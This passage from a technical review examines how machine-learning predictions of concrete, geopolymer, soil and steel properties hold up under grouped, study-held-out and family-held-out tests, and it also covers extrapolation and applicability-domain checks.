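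The 17 inputs covered the ingredient quantities, the curing temperature and time, the binder's oxide composition, and the specimen shape (cube or cylinder). The researchers divided cylinder strengths by 0.82 to convert them to cube strengths. They had originally filled in missing values before splitting the data, but they rebuilt the analysis to fill in missing curing times using the median from each training set. For the random split, they trained four models on 770 mixes and tested them on the other 193. They then held out each publication in turn and predicted its mixes from all the others. They excluded one publication with a single result, which left 85.

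| Model | Random-split R² | Random-split RMSE (MPa) | Median leave-one-study-out R² | Studies with negative R², of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.801 | 7.21 | −0.328 | 49 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.760 | 7.92 | −0.304 | 53 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.740 | 8.26 | −0.523 | 54 |
| Linear regression | 0.353 | 13.01 | −0.691 | 71 |

XGBoost reached an R² of 0.5 or better in only 14 studies. The authors think even these results may be slightly optimistic, because they counted two papers from one laboratory as separate studies and tuned XGBoost once, on data that included studies they later held out.

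The fall in R² from 0.801 to −0.328 doesn't measure how much the error grew, because the two values use different baselines. The random split compares the model with the mean of a varied test set, whose standard deviation was about 16 MPa. The leave-one-study-out test compares it with the mean of a single study, which nobody would know before testing the mixes, and strengths within one study often vary much less. Since R² = 1 − (RMSE/s)², where s is the standard deviation of the test set, a value of −0.328 means that the RMSE is 1.15 times the study's standard deviation. The RMSE would be 7.2 MPa in a study with a standard deviation of 6.3 MPa, which is no worse than under the random split, and 13.8 MPa in a study with a standard deviation of 12 MPa.

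Small studies make the problem worse. If a paper reports two mixes at 40 and 42 MPa and the model predicts both 5 MPa too high, R² is −24. Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal warn about this effect and say that their conclusion holds under other summary statistics. However, readers have to get the pooled RMSE, the number an engineer would most want to compare with 7.21 MPa, from the released code.

A model with a negative R² may still be useful for choosing trial mixes, because that requires only a correct ranking. A model that overestimates every mix in a study by 10 MPa may have a very poor R² and still rank the mixes perfectly. To justify this use, a developer should report the rank correlation within each held-out study.

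The authors also say that they have shown the size of the gap but not its cause. They suspect that mixes from one research group share unrecorded features, such as aggregate source and mixing order. But held-out studies may also cover different ranges of ingredients, follow other testing standards or contain reporting errors. The cause matters to anyone trying to improve the model. Whatever the cause, an engineer with concrete from a new laboratory faces all of these differences at once and has no reason to expect the 7.21 MPa error.

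### A milder result for one-part geopolymers

*Interpretable Machine Learning for One-Part Fly-Ash/Slag Geopolymer Strength Prediction* (2026) reports a much better score for a related material, in which the alkali is a dry powder and the user adds only water. The data cover 80 pastes from 12 studies. XGBoost had an R² of 0.90 on a random test set and 0.61 on studies left out of training entirely.

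The R² of 0.61 is for all 80 predictions pooled, so it isn't comparable with a median of separate R² values for each study. The wide range of strengths, from 2 to 102 MPa, also raises it. The RMSE rose from 8.3 MPa under the random split to 15.5 MPa, about a third of the mean strength. For individual studies, the RMSE ranged from 1 to 26 MPa and R² from strongly negative to 0.99. An error of this size might be tolerable for choosing trial mixes, but not for supplying a design strength.

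In the geopolymer data, much of the drop in R² from 0.90 on the random test set to 0.61 on held-out studies may be due to a lucky draw of test pastes rather than leakage. The random test set had only 16 pastes, and five-fold cross-validation with random folds gave an average R² of 0.65 (standard deviation 0.13 between folds), close to the score for held-out studies. A developer who wants to measure leakage should compare cross-validation using random folds with cross-validation using folds grouped by study, and calculate the score in the same way both times.

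### Soil compaction under three splits

Youwai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with their 2,854 Proctor tests, keeping the records, six inputs and models the same and changing only how they formed the folds. The grouped folds kept all records from one publication, site or US state together, giving 162 groups. The source-held-out folds removed one of the six datasets at a time. The results below are for TabPFN, a neural network that was pretrained on synthetic tables and needs no tuning.

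| Split | Density R² | Density MAE (Mg/m³) | Water content R² | Water content MAE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.824 | 0.066 | 0.784 | 1.87 |
| Grouped | 0.727 | 0.086 | 0.696 | 2.28 |
| Source held out | 0.520 | 0.116 | 0.614 | 2.76 |

The random and grouped models trained on almost exactly the same number of records, so a shortage of data cannot explain why the density error rose by 30%. Under the random split, 96.6% of the test records shared a group with at least one training record, and 40.1% had inputs identical to those of a training record.

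Removing those exact matches barely changed the random-split score. The soil study merged each set of records with identical inputs into one record with the median result, which left 2,126 records. The random-split R² changed by −0.005 for density and +0.002 for water content, whereas grouping had lowered it by about 0.10. The study concludes that shared provenance, not duplication, inflates the random-split score. A developer can therefore remove every duplicate and still have most of the leak. This isn't a general rule, because in the solar-cell archive, keeping duplicates together accounted for almost half of LightGBM's total rise in error.

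The check does not show which part of the shared provenance matters. Records from one group may be near-copies, share one laboratory's practices, or come from similar ground. Most of the groups by weight are US states within a single testing programme that followed one protocol, so holding out a state tests the model mainly on new ground and hardly at all on new laboratory practice. The drop to 0.520 could also come from a smaller training set, because one source supplies 69% of the records and holding it out leaves only 878 for training.

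Averages over all groups also hide the worst cases. When each of the 162 groups was held out in turn, the study's boosted-tree model had a mean absolute error of 0.066 Mg/m³ for the median group, 0.110 at the 90th percentile and 0.268 for the worst group, which is roughly 14% of a typical maximum density. Many groups contain a single soil, so the worst figure may reflect one unusual or faulty test, but an engineer opening a new borrow pit cannot know in advance whether its soil will be unusual too.

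Random splits can also mislead developers about which model to choose. For density, XGBoost scored higher than an ordinary neural network under the random split (0.819 against 0.791) but lower with a source held out (0.392 against 0.577). Much of XGBoost's drop came from how it handled missing values. Filling the gaps with the training median and adding a column to mark them raised its source-held-out score to 0.597 and barely changed its random-split score. Han and Zhou found the same problem with solar cells. Seven models ranked in much the same order under two random splits, with a median rank correlation of 0.86, but the correlation between a random split and an institution split was −0.25. This is why step 4 of the procedure keeps groups whole during tuning.

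### Why importance plots cannot settle the matter

Many papers support a random-split score with a feature-importance plot, which shows how strongly each input affects the model's predictions. The most common method, SHAP, takes the difference in MPa between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. If cement or slag ranks highest, authors often take this as a sign that the model reflects real chemistry.

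Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal calculated SHAP values for their XGBoost model. Slag content ranked first, as a concrete specialist would expect, and specimen shape ranked second. Specimen shape ranked first on XGBoost's own measure of importance. Shape does affect measured strength, and dividing by 0.82 may not have removed the whole effect, because that factor comes mainly from Portland-cement concrete. But most studies test only cubes or only cylinders, so the shape column also separates one set of studies from another, along with their national standards and laboratory habits. A large SHAP value doesn't show whether the model is using the physical effect of shape or using shape to identify which set of studies a result came from.

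A fingerprint can also look plausible. An unusual curing temperature or a particular amount of slag can identify a study, and an expert who saw it ranked high in the list would probably be reassured. The authors calculated the SHAP values on the training mixes, using a model with the same settings that then gave a negative R² for 49 of 85 unseen studies. Slag ranked first, which was plausible but did not reveal this problem. SHAP can also divide credit arbitrarily between correlated inputs, such as slag content and the binder's calcium oxide.

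Removing an input and repeating the grouped test gives better evidence. When Youwai and colleagues removed the soil's plasticity limits, the boosted-tree model's R² for density fell by 0.169 under random folds and by 0.188 under grouped folds. Removing the grading lowered it by 0.140 and 0.210, respectively. If these inputs had served mainly to identify the source, removing them should have lowered R² less under grouped folds, where the source is absent from the training data, but it lowered R² more. Pacheco-Torgal and Iqbal list a model without specimen shape as necessary further work. Their released code also includes a test that tries to predict the study from the 17 inputs. Success would show that the inputs can identify the study, but not that the strength model uses them to do so.

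### Plants that make the same mixes every week

A grouped test can be too harsh if the model will be used on materials it was trained on. The roughly 70,000 results in *Comparative Assessment of Concrete Compressive Strength Prediction at Industry Scale* come from only 142 mix designs, an average of almost 500 results per mix, and three plants produced most of the concrete. A plant predicting next week's deliveries of an established mix already has results showing how that mix departs from the average. Holding out the whole mix would discard that information.

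Etim, Arab and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Based Analysis of Industrially Produced Concrete*, studied 2,617 samples that a British ready-mix supplier tested over a year. Adding the mix specification as an input improved the predictions significantly, and the best model had an R² of 0.75. This input is sensible for a supplier with a fixed catalogue, but it has no useful value for a recipe the supplier has never made, so the improvement is not evidence of better predictions for new mixes.

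A random split is still the wrong test for the plant. It can put cylinders from the same truckload in both the training and test sets, whereas next week's truckload will have no cylinders in the training data. The plant should train the model on earlier months and test it on later ones, keeping each truckload whole. This also tests the model under changes in the weather and in cement deliveries. The plant should then compare the model's predictions with the recent average strength of each mix, because when mixes range from weak fill to strong structural concrete, a model can have a high R² even if it does no better than that average.

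### Which split answers which question

The right way to group the data is by whatever will be new when someone uses the model, as *Model validation in machine learning* recommends. A random split is useful for measuring how well a model fills gaps among materials that a laboratory has already tested, but it cannot support a claim about a new mix. If the group labels are missing, a developer can often rebuild the mix labels by matching ingredient quantities, but may have to go back to the original papers for the study labels, as with Yeh's table. None of these splits deliberately holds out a whole family of materials, such as every concrete with a new type of binder.

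| What will be new in use | Suitable split | What the measured error describes |
|---|---|---|
| A missing result for a mix already tested at other ages | Random, by record | Filling gaps in an existing set of tests |
| A later delivery of an established mix | By date, with each truckload kept whole | Forecasting at the same plant |
| A new recipe from the same laboratory and materials | Grouped by mix | Choosing the laboratory's next trial mixes |
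| A mix or soil from another laboratory or project | Leave-one-study-out, with papers from one laboratory kept together | Using a published model on a new project |
| Results from another testing programme | Source held out | Moving a model between agencies or databases |

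## Testing on new material types and independent datasets

A leave-one-study-out test measures how well a model predicts results from a new laboratory, but the training data may already include the same material. If a table contains forty studies of fly-ash concrete, holding out one of them leaves thirty-nine in training. An engineer can learn little from the result about how well the model predicts the behaviour of concrete made with calcined clay, a heat-treated clay that can replace part of the cement, if no study in the table used it. Yet predictions are most attractive for new materials, because few test results exist for them.

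A developer can test a model on out-of-distribution materials, which differ systematically from the training data, in three ways: withhold a whole family of materials, withhold a cluster of similar mixes found by an algorithm, or predict an independently assembled dataset. A random split is a poor substitute because, as *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a software company's account of its materials platform, notes, scientists tend to measure many small variations around a few successful parent materials.

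### Choosing what to withhold

The material withheld for testing should differ from the training data in the same way as the material engineers will later need predictions for. Suppose a producer has results for plain, slag and fly-ash concretes and wants to start using calcined clay. The closest available test is to withhold every mix that contains slag, including blends of slag and fly ash, train the model on the remaining mixes, and predict the withheld ones. The producer can then do the same with fly ash. If the blends stayed in the training data, the test would only cover new proportions of a known ingredient.

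Papers on a new binder usually include plain concretes from the same laboratory for comparison. Leaving these in the training data gives the model some information about that laboratory's aggregates and methods. The test is then fair if the engineer's own laboratory has already supplied training data, but too lenient if it hasn't.

Sometimes the engineer will have a few results for the new material. *DSC curve fingerprints directly encode mechanical properties of aluminum alloys* (2026) tests this situation by withholding each of four alloys from the training data in turn, then repeating the exercise with measurements from one to three processing conditions of the withheld alloy added back. For engineers who want a material that outperforms every material in the dataset, *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) describes a method by Xiong and colleagues, who withhold materials whose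 values of the predicted property fall within a given range.

| Planned use | What to withhold | What stays in training |
|---|---|---|
| A cement substitute absent from the data | Every mix with one of the existing substitutes, each in turn | Plain concretes and mixes with other substitutes |
| A new combination of familiar substitutes | All blends with two or more substitutes | Plain concretes and blends with one substitute |
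| A new material at a new laboratory | The family, plus every other mix from the papers that report it | Papers that do not mention the family |
| A new material after a few trial batches | The family, except for a few complete mixes | Those mixes and all other families |
| A concrete stronger than any in the table | All mixes above a chosen strength | Weaker mixes |

The developer should make this choice before looking at any scores, since some families are much easier to predict than others.

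### Predicting complex cement blends from simpler ones

Li and colleagues used their database of 8,979 strength results to test models on new combinations of familiar cement substitutes. They trained the models on concretes with plain Portland cement or with one substitute, such as slag or limestone powder, then predicted the strength of blends with two or three substitutes. Such blends may save more carbon, but the database holds fewer of them.

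The basic inputs were the mix proportions relative to the binder, the curing conditions and the specimen's dimensions. With these inputs and all the available training data, XGBoost had an RMSE of more than 14 MPa on the withheld blends, much higher than on a random test set. This is about 30% of the database's mean strength of 47.2 MPa. Strengths in the whole database have a standard deviation of 23.8 MPa. If the withheld blends vary as much, an RMSE of 14 MPa corresponds to an R² of 0.65, which could make the error look acceptable.

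The researchers next moved randomly chosen results for the complex blends from the test set to the training set and refitted the model. This imitates a laboratory that tests some of the new material and then updates its predictions. They did this first with the basic inputs alone and then with six added descriptors of the binder (its fineness and its calcium, silicon, aluminium, iron and magnesium oxide contents). To reach an RMSE of 10 MPa, the model needed about 50 added results with the descriptors and more than 100 without them.

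A simple calculation suggests why chemistry could help. If cement contains 64% calcium oxide, slag 40% and fly ash 5%, a binder of half cement, a quarter slag and a quarter fly ash contains about 43%. A two-component blend of 65% cement and 35% fly ash contains about the same amount, and could be in the training data. The descriptor therefore places the unfamiliar blend next to a familiar one, but the two may differ in strength because slag and fly ash react at different rates.

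An engineer should be cautious about planning for 50 tests based on this result. The 50 are individual strength results, and the database has about three per mix, at different ages or under different conditions. A random draw of 50 would therefore cover nearly 50 mixes from many laboratories. The procedure, as the researchers describe it, could leave other results for the same mixes in the test set, a leak that a grouped split prevents. A laboratory that casts 17 mixes and crushes each at three ages also gets about 50 results, but all from one set of raw materials. It would probably need more results to reach 10 MPa across the whole family, but might need fewer if it wanted predictions for its own materials only.

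The starting error of 14 MPa may also be lower than a new user would see. The training data included blends with a single substitute, so the test mainly covered new combinations of ingredients rather than new ingredients. Many papers on complex blends also report simpler mixes for comparison, and these would have stayed in the training data. Even the improved error of 10 MPa is about twice that of BOxCrete, whose developers use it to propose trial mixes. The model might be accurate enough to rule out very weak mixes, but an engineer could not use its prediction as a design strength.

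### Withholding whole families of steel

Similar tests on steel cover more families and more ways of splitting the data. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of testing tensile-strength predictions on SteelBench, a benchmark whose main set has 1,636 records from 594 grades. A grade is a standard type of steel, and a family is a group of related grades, such as the duplex stainless steels. CatBoost, like gradient boosting, is a boosted-tree method.

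| What the researchers withheld | Records | Gradient boosting R² | Gradient boosting RMSE (MPa) | CatBoost R² | CatBoost RMSE (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 1,636 | 0.859 | 114 | 0.861 | 113 |
| Whole grades | 1,636 | 0.669 | 175 | 0.705 | 165 |
| Whole families | 1,351 | 0.113 | 218 | 0.354 | 186 |
| Whole data sources | 1,636 | 0.169 | 277 | 0.106 | 287 |

Withholding steel families from training reduced the R² of gradient boosting from 0.86 to 0.11 and nearly doubled its RMSE, to 218 MPa. The fall in R² looks worse than the rise in RMSE partly because the family test excluded families with few records, and the remaining steels varied less in strength. The scores imply that the standard deviation of strength was about 304 MPa in the full set and 232 MPa in the reduced one. If the steels had varied as much as those in the full set, the same RMSE would correspond to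 an R² of 0.48.

The true score may be lower than 0.48, because the excluded families may be the hardest to predict. In a separate run with all 17 families, gradient boosting had an R² of −0.03 with its basic inputs and 0.22 with extra metallurgical ones. Setting a minimum family size is a reasonable way to avoid judging a model on two or three records, but it can remove the rare materials that a family test is supposed to represent.

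CatBoost's R² also varied greatly between families, from −2.93 for low-carbon steel to 0.49 for martensitic stainless steel. The model did worse than guessing the family's own mean in eight of the twelve families reported, although that mean is as hard to beat as the study mean in a leave-one-study-out test. A developer who had withheld only martensitic stainless steel would have reached a much more favourable conclusion than one who had withheld only low-carbon steel. The blended-cement experiment cannot show how much its error would change with another family, because its ten runs used different random seeds but always withheld the same family of blends.

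### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Many tables have no family labels, and some materials have no natural boundary between them. *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* credits Meredig and colleagues with an alternative, the leave-one-cluster-out test. An algorithm groups records with similar inputs into clusters, and the developer withholds each cluster in turn.

Cirrincione and Grassia (2026), in *Incremental Transformer for Surrogate-Based Inverse Design of Geopolymer Mixtures*, applied this test to 274 concretes with an alkali-activated binder of fly ash and slag. Many of the 19 inputs were closely related, so they first combined them into fewer variables. They chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares each mix's closeness to its own cluster with its closeness to the nearest other cluster. Three clusters scored best: 198 mixes with mixed binders, 40 with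 fly ash alone, and 36 with a lot of slag and water.

Under repeated random cross-validation, the best model had an RMSE of 2.48 MPa and an R² of 0.951. On withheld clusters, its RMSE rose to about 14.2 MPa. The random cross-validation scores imply that the strengths had a standard deviation of about 11 MPa, so predicting the overall mean of 43 MPa for every mix would have produced a smaller error than the model did on the withheld clusters.

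The size of the increase is hard to interpret, though. Some recipes appear more than once in the dataset, so leakage may have made the random-split error too low. That error, an RMSE of 2.48 MPa, is only about 6% of the mean strength, close to the scatter between laboratories. In the cluster test, withholding the largest cluster left only 76 mixes for training, so some of the error could come from the small training set rather than the change of material.

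Uneven clusters are a general problem with the method. Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022), in *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation*, examined how the range of cluster sizes affects the measured error. They recommend transforming the data with a kernel function before clustering, which gives the developer some control over the sizes. The clusters also depend on which inputs the developer includes and how they are scaled, and they may not match any change an engineer would make in practice. Cirrincione and Grassia call their result a stress test, which seems right. A developer who knows which new binder will be used will learn more by withholding a comparable binder from training than by withholding a cluster.

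### Predicting somebody else's data

An independent dataset differs from the training data in materials, laboratories and reporting habits all at once, as a new user's data would. *Comparison of machine learning techniques to predict the compressive strength of concrete* trained four models on Yeh's data and then tested them on 22 mixes from 11 papers and eight countries.

| Measure, range over four models | Cross-validation on 329 of Yeh's records | 22 independent mixes |
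|---|---|---|
| MAE (MPa) | 1.96–2.26 | 3.04–4.04 |
| RMSE (MPa) | 3.40–3.73 | 3.75–4.67 |
| R² | 0.79–0.83 | 0.37–0.59 |

Much of the fall in R² comes from the narrower range of the new mixes. Their standard deviation works out at about 5.9 MPa, compared with about 8 MPa for Yeh's records, so R² would have fallen to about 0.66 even if the RMSE had stayed at 3.4 MPa. The mean absolute error, which is a better guide here, rose by more than half.

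The RMSE rose by much less, probably because the small sample contained few very large errors. On Yeh's records, fewer than 3% of predictions were wrong by more than 10 MPa. At that rate, 22 mixes would include less than one such error on average. Even if the 22 predictions had included no such errors, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 13%. The test therefore gives some evidence about typical errors on ordinary concrete from other laboratories, but almost none about the rare overestimates that matter most for safety.

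It was also a fairly easy test. The papers were about steel-slag concrete, but the researchers took only the reference mixes with conventional aggregate. They also kept only strengths between 15 and 50 MPa, a filter that an engineer can't apply before testing a mix. They attribute the larger errors to changes in cement and admixtures since the tests in Yeh's sources, and to the similar local materials in the mostly Taiwanese data. Both explanations are plausible, but 22 mixes are too few to separate them. The researchers recommend using such models only for specimens from the laboratories that supplied the training data. That is sensible for design values but may be too strict for choosing trial mixes, where a prediction with an error of 3 to 4 MPa could still be useful.

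Volkov and colleagues report a much less favourable case in SteelBench. Models trained on 2,219 compiled records were tested on 60 laboratory measurements from four grades. R² was between −3.4 and −5.3, so the RMSE was 2.1 to 2.5 times the standard deviation of the measurements.

Other external tests of concrete models are difficult to use as evidence. In *Comparative Performance Analysis of Machine Learning Models for Compressive Strength Prediction* (2025), the researchers trained models on Yeh's 1,030 records and tested them on 952 results for recycled-aggregate concrete, in which crushed demolition waste replaces some of the natural stone or sand. Their best combination of models had an RMSE of 4.5 MPa on a random test set from Yeh's table. They conclude that the external test confirmed robust generalizability, but they support this with a plot and give no RMSE, MAE or R² for that test.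 The 952 results also come from only five publications.

Another reason for doubt is that the researchers adapted the training data from Yeh's ordinary concretes, using a standard strength formula with coefficients for recycled aggregate. None of the model's eight inputs is the proportion of recycled aggregate, so the model makes the same prediction for two mixes that differ only in that proportion. The researchers list the lack of recycled-aggregate mixes in the training data as a limitation.

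Small external samples can also make large errors look acceptable. *A Data-Driven Multi-Objective Approach for Predicting Mechanical Performance, Flowability, and Porosity* (2025) tested predictions of five properties of ultra-high-performance concrete, a very strong and dense material, using one outside dataset for each property. The maximum errors were 12.4% for compressive strength, 3.1% for flexural strength, 2.6% for tensile strength, 8.3% for flowability and 8.6% for porosity. The researchers call this excellent generalization, but 12.4% is almost 19 MPa on a 150 MPa concrete. The maximum error also tends to rise with sample size, and one dataset per property cannot show how errors vary between laboratories.

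External validation requires, at minimum, comparing predictions with measurements. *Machine learning driven optimization of biomedical waste ash concrete for sustainable construction* includes a table of external results that lists recipes and predicted strengths, but no measured strengths. Cement contents in these mixes range from about 247 to 485 kg/m³, yet the predicted 28-day strength stays between 31.80 and 31.86 MPa. A model whose predictions barely change when the cement content nearly doubles needs investigating before anyone uses it.

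Developers can often build a better test by waiting for new data. *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction* reports that models trained on the 2018 version of the Materials Project, a large database of compounds, could perform far worse on compounds that were new in the 2021 version. Researchers working on concrete could similarly freeze a model and predict the strength of every suitable mix in papers published afterwards. They should report the number of papers and mixes, the signed errors in MPa, and the rules for selecting mixes, which should not depend on the measured strength.

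### Whether more data and better descriptors close the gap

Some researchers attribute these failures to small datasets and crude inputs, and expect larger databases to correct them. The blended-cement experiment gives this view some support. As Li and colleagues enlarged the training set, the random-split error fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same percentage. The error on complex blends also fell noticeably, and adding binder descriptors reduced it further. Random forest and LightGBM showed the same trends as XGBoost.

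Error that follows a power law can fall slowly, however. If each doubling of the data cuts the error by 10%, halving the error takes almost a hundred times as much data. The curve must also flatten as it nears the error floor.

These learning curves have a more basic limit, because the researchers made the smaller training sets by sampling records at random from the same database. Even a tenth of the 8,979 records would average about three for each of the 278 papers. The curves therefore show the benefit of adding results for kinds of material already in the database, but an engineer with a new binder needs to know the benefit of adding new kinds. To measure that, a developer would have to add whole studies or material families one at a time and plot the error against the number included.

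In the SteelBench learning curve, the gap in R² between random and grade-grouped tests narrowed from 0.341 with 20% of the data to 0.317 with half and 0.217 with all of it. However, the two tests used different numbers of records (2,219 and 1,209 at the full setting), and Volkov and colleagues say the results don't establish how the gap would behave with a larger, matched training set. The curve also concerns new grades, not new families, which the table above shows are harder to predict.

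Evidence is mixed on whether adding descriptors improves predictions. In the run with all 17 steel families, descriptors based on metallurgical theory raised the R² of gradient boosting by 0.25 but lowered that of CatBoost by 0.14. In a test on four laboratory grades, a different set of descriptors raised the R² of a linear model from −2.04 to 0.20 but lowered that of gradient boosting from −1.39 to −1.74. Durdy and colleagues found that domain knowledge did not improve performance in most of the materials tasks they tried. The main exception was predicting band gaps, an electronic property.

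A descriptor can help with a new family only if it affects strength there in much the same way as in the training data. Calcium content may do so for blends of familiar cement substitutes but not for a binder that hardens by another reaction. The random-split score is little help in judging whether a descriptor will be useful for a new family. In the concrete database, the binder descriptors improved that score only slightly to modestly, yet they halved the number of added tests needed for the complex blends. A developer has to repeat the withheld-family test with and without the descriptors, using the same model that engineers will receive.

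## What models do outside their training data, and how to detect it

A test on withheld families gives an average error for unfamiliar materials, but an engineer using the finished model usually has a single mix and first needs to know whether it is unfamiliar. The prediction rarely shows this, because a model will calculate a strength for any recipe. Far from the training data, the predicted strength depends more on the model's mathematics than on how concrete behaves.

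### Three models beyond the last test result

Suppose a laboratory has tested five concretes that differ only in water–binder ratio, the mass of water divided by the mass of cement and its substitutes. As the ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.60 in steps of 0.05, the strength falls from 50 to 44, 39, 34 and 30 MPa, or about 12% per step. If that pattern continues, a concrete with a ratio of 0.80 will have a strength of about 18 MPa.

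A decision tree makes its last split at a water-cement ratio of 0.575, between the two wettest concretes in the training data. Every higher ratio falls into the same final group, so the tree predicts 30 MPa for all of them. Boosted trees add up many such constants and random forests average them, so the result is also a constant.

A common type of neural network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. With one input variable, the network's output is a chain of straight segments, and the last segment extends indefinitely. If that segment passes through the last two results, its slope is −80 MPa per unit of water–binder ratio, and the network predicts 30 − 80 × 0.20 = 14 MPa at a ratio of 0.80.

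A Gaussian process with a standard kernel drifts back to its mean, which developers often set to the average of the training data, here 39.4 MPa. With an exponential kernel and no test scatter, the estimate at a distance h beyond the last result is

mean + (last result − mean) × e^(−h/ℓ)

where ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades. With ℓ = 0.1, the estimate at 0.80 is 39.4 − 9.4 × 0.135 = 38.1 MPa. Smoother kernels continue the trend for a short distance before they turn back.

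| Water–binder ratio | Assumed real strength (MPa) | Tree (MPa) | ReLU network (MPa) | Gaussian process (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (tested) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.70 | 23 | 30 | 22 | 36 |
| 0.80 | 18 | 30 | 14 | 38 |
| 1.00 | 11 | 30 | −2 | 39 |

All three models fit the five test results perfectly, so comparing their errors on those results doesn't help in choosing between them. The Gaussian process even predicts that adding water beyond a water-cement ratio of 0.60 makes concrete stronger.

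*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of a trained two-layer ReLU network quickly approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't automatically extend to the smoother units in many current networks. One such unit, the GELU, flattens for large negative inputs and grows for large positive ones, but the output of a network of GELUs grew without limit in both directions.

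Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, found all three patterns in data on the heating demand of simulated buildings. They trained models on buildings with glazing ratios up to 25% and predicted demand at 40%, where the actual average was 25.4 kWh/m². Two tree-based models predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. A group of neural networks continued the trend, predicting 24.5, and a Gaussian process reversed it, predicting 21.9.

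The networks came closest there, but that isn't a general reason to prefer them. Across seven engineering datasets, the three methods with the smallest errors under severe shifts all used trees, with an RMSE of 18% to 19% of the target's range. Two neural-network methods had the largest errors, at 36% and 39%. A likely reason is that trees predict a constant outside their training data, which stays within the range of past results, while networks can extend a line with the wrong slope far beyond that range. On one of the datasets, Yeh's concrete table, the typical error rose 3.6-fold when the researchers trained on results up to 28 days and predicted results for older concrete.

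### Why the user gets no warning

Silent extrapolation is a prediction outside the conditions that the training data cover, with no warning to the user. The tree's prediction of 30 MPa at a ratio of 0.80 is an example. It is an ordinary strength, and the software produces it in the same way as a prediction between two tested mixes. Users can't detect the extrapolation from the published R² or RMSE either, because the mixes used to calculate those figures came from the same range as the training mixes.

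The standard deviation of a Gaussian process's estimate gives some warning. In the example, it reaches 7.9 MPa at a ratio of 0.80 if the developer has set the overall spread of strengths to 8 MPa. Even so, the assumed real strength is 2.5 standard deviations below the estimate, and an engineer who copies only the estimate into a spreadsheet loses the warning. How the standard deviation grows also depends on the kernel, which the developer has to choose without any data from the region where the model is extrapolating.

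### New combinations of familiar values

A mix can be unlike anything in the training data even when every ingredient is within its tested range. Concretes with little water usually contain a lot of superplasticizer, because they would otherwise be too stiff to compact. Suppose a dataset has water–binder ratios from 0.25 to 0.65 and superplasticizer doses from 0 to 2.2% of the binder. A recipe with a ratio of 0.30 and a dose of 0.1% is within both ranges, but no laboratory may ever have made anything like it. A model that has learned to associate low water contents with high strength will probably predict a strong concrete, but the real one may be full of voids.

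The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each of the eight inputs in Yeh's table could only be low, medium or high, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, but the table has 1,030 records.

A combination of inputs can be far from the training data even when each input is within its range. In *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration*, He, Li and Gong (2026) collected 3,053 strength results for alkali-activated slag. They varied age, alkali dose, the proportion of silica in the activator, water content and the slag's estimated reactivity on a grid, keeping each input within its range in the data. Of the 144,144 grid points, 4,464 failed a check that the assumed ingredients could supply the required quantities. The researchers removed 85,025 of the remaining 139,680 points, or 61%, because the combination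 of inputs was too far from the real mixes.

### Why optimisers find these regions

An optimiser is a program that searches thousands of possible recipes for the one with the best predicted properties. When it is set to find a cheap or low-carbon mix, it tends to move towards recipes unlike those in the training data.

The tree in the first example shows one reason. Suppose the optimiser searches for the lowest-carbon mix with a predicted strength of at least 30 MPa. At 180 kg of water per cubic metre, raising the water–binder ratio from 0.60 to 0.80 reduces the binder from 300 to 225 kg. If the binder is all cement, this saves about 69 kg of CO₂, using He and colleagues' emission factor of 0.922 kg of CO₂ per kilogram of cement. The predicted strength stays at 30 MPa, so the optimiser keeps removing cement until it reaches a preset limit.

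Selecting the candidate with the highest prediction also favours predictions that are too high. If 100 candidates have the same real strength and their predictions have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest prediction will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. Cirrincione and Grassia measured errors of roughly 2.5 MPa under random cross-validation and 14 MPa on withheld clusters of geopolymer concrete. With these as the standard deviations, the highest prediction would be about 6 MPa and 35 MPa too high, respectively. The candidate with the highest prediction is therefore more likely to come from a region where the model is poor.

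Cirrincione and Grassia distinguish physically invalid recipes, which break an explicit rule (for example, with a negative quantity or an impossible curing setting), from unsupported recipes, which may obey every rule but are far from any mix in the data. To measure support, they score each recipe by its distance to the nearest of several representative mixes, called prototypes. In the training data, 95% of mixes scored below 6.51 and 99% below 11.38.

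They searched for mixes with predicted strengths of 30, 40, 50 and 60 MPa in three ways: with no constraints, with penalties for breaking rules, and with a further penalty for lack of support in the training data. Some mixes broke the rules, some lacked support, and some did both.

| Target (MPa) | Penalties in the search | Predicted strength (MPa) | Rules broken | Support score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
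| 50 | None | 50.00 | 1 | 1.13 | Invalid but supported |
| 30 | Rules | 30.00 | 0 | 41.29 | Valid but unsupported |
| 40 | None | 39.99 | 1 | 38.84 | Invalid and unsupported |
| 50 | Rules and support | 50.03 | 0 | 2.71 | Valid and supported |

An engineer who checked only quantities and ratios would accept the 30 MPa recipe in the second row, although its support score is more than three times the 99% limit. Penalties don't entirely stop the search from moving towards the edge of the data. For a target of 40 MPa, the search with both penalties found a mix with a carbon figure of 78, compared with averages of 122 to 146 for the three clusters in the data. The mix's support score was 11.04, just inside the 99% limit. A laboratory should cast such a mix before anyone relies on its predicted strength of 42 MPa.

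### Measuring how far a mix is from the data

A model's applicability domain is the range of materials and conditions for which its developer claims the measured accuracy. Software can check in several ways whether a new mix falls within this domain. Most checks first standardise each input by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation, because otherwise an aggregate content near 1,000 kg would outweigh a superplasticizer dose of 5 kg.

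A **range check** passes a mix if every input is between the lowest and highest values in the training data. Youwai and colleagues build this check into their released soil predictor, which flags, for example, a plastic limit outside 1.0% to 49.3%. The check catches the water–binder ratio of 0.80 but misses unfamiliar combinations of inputs that are each within range.

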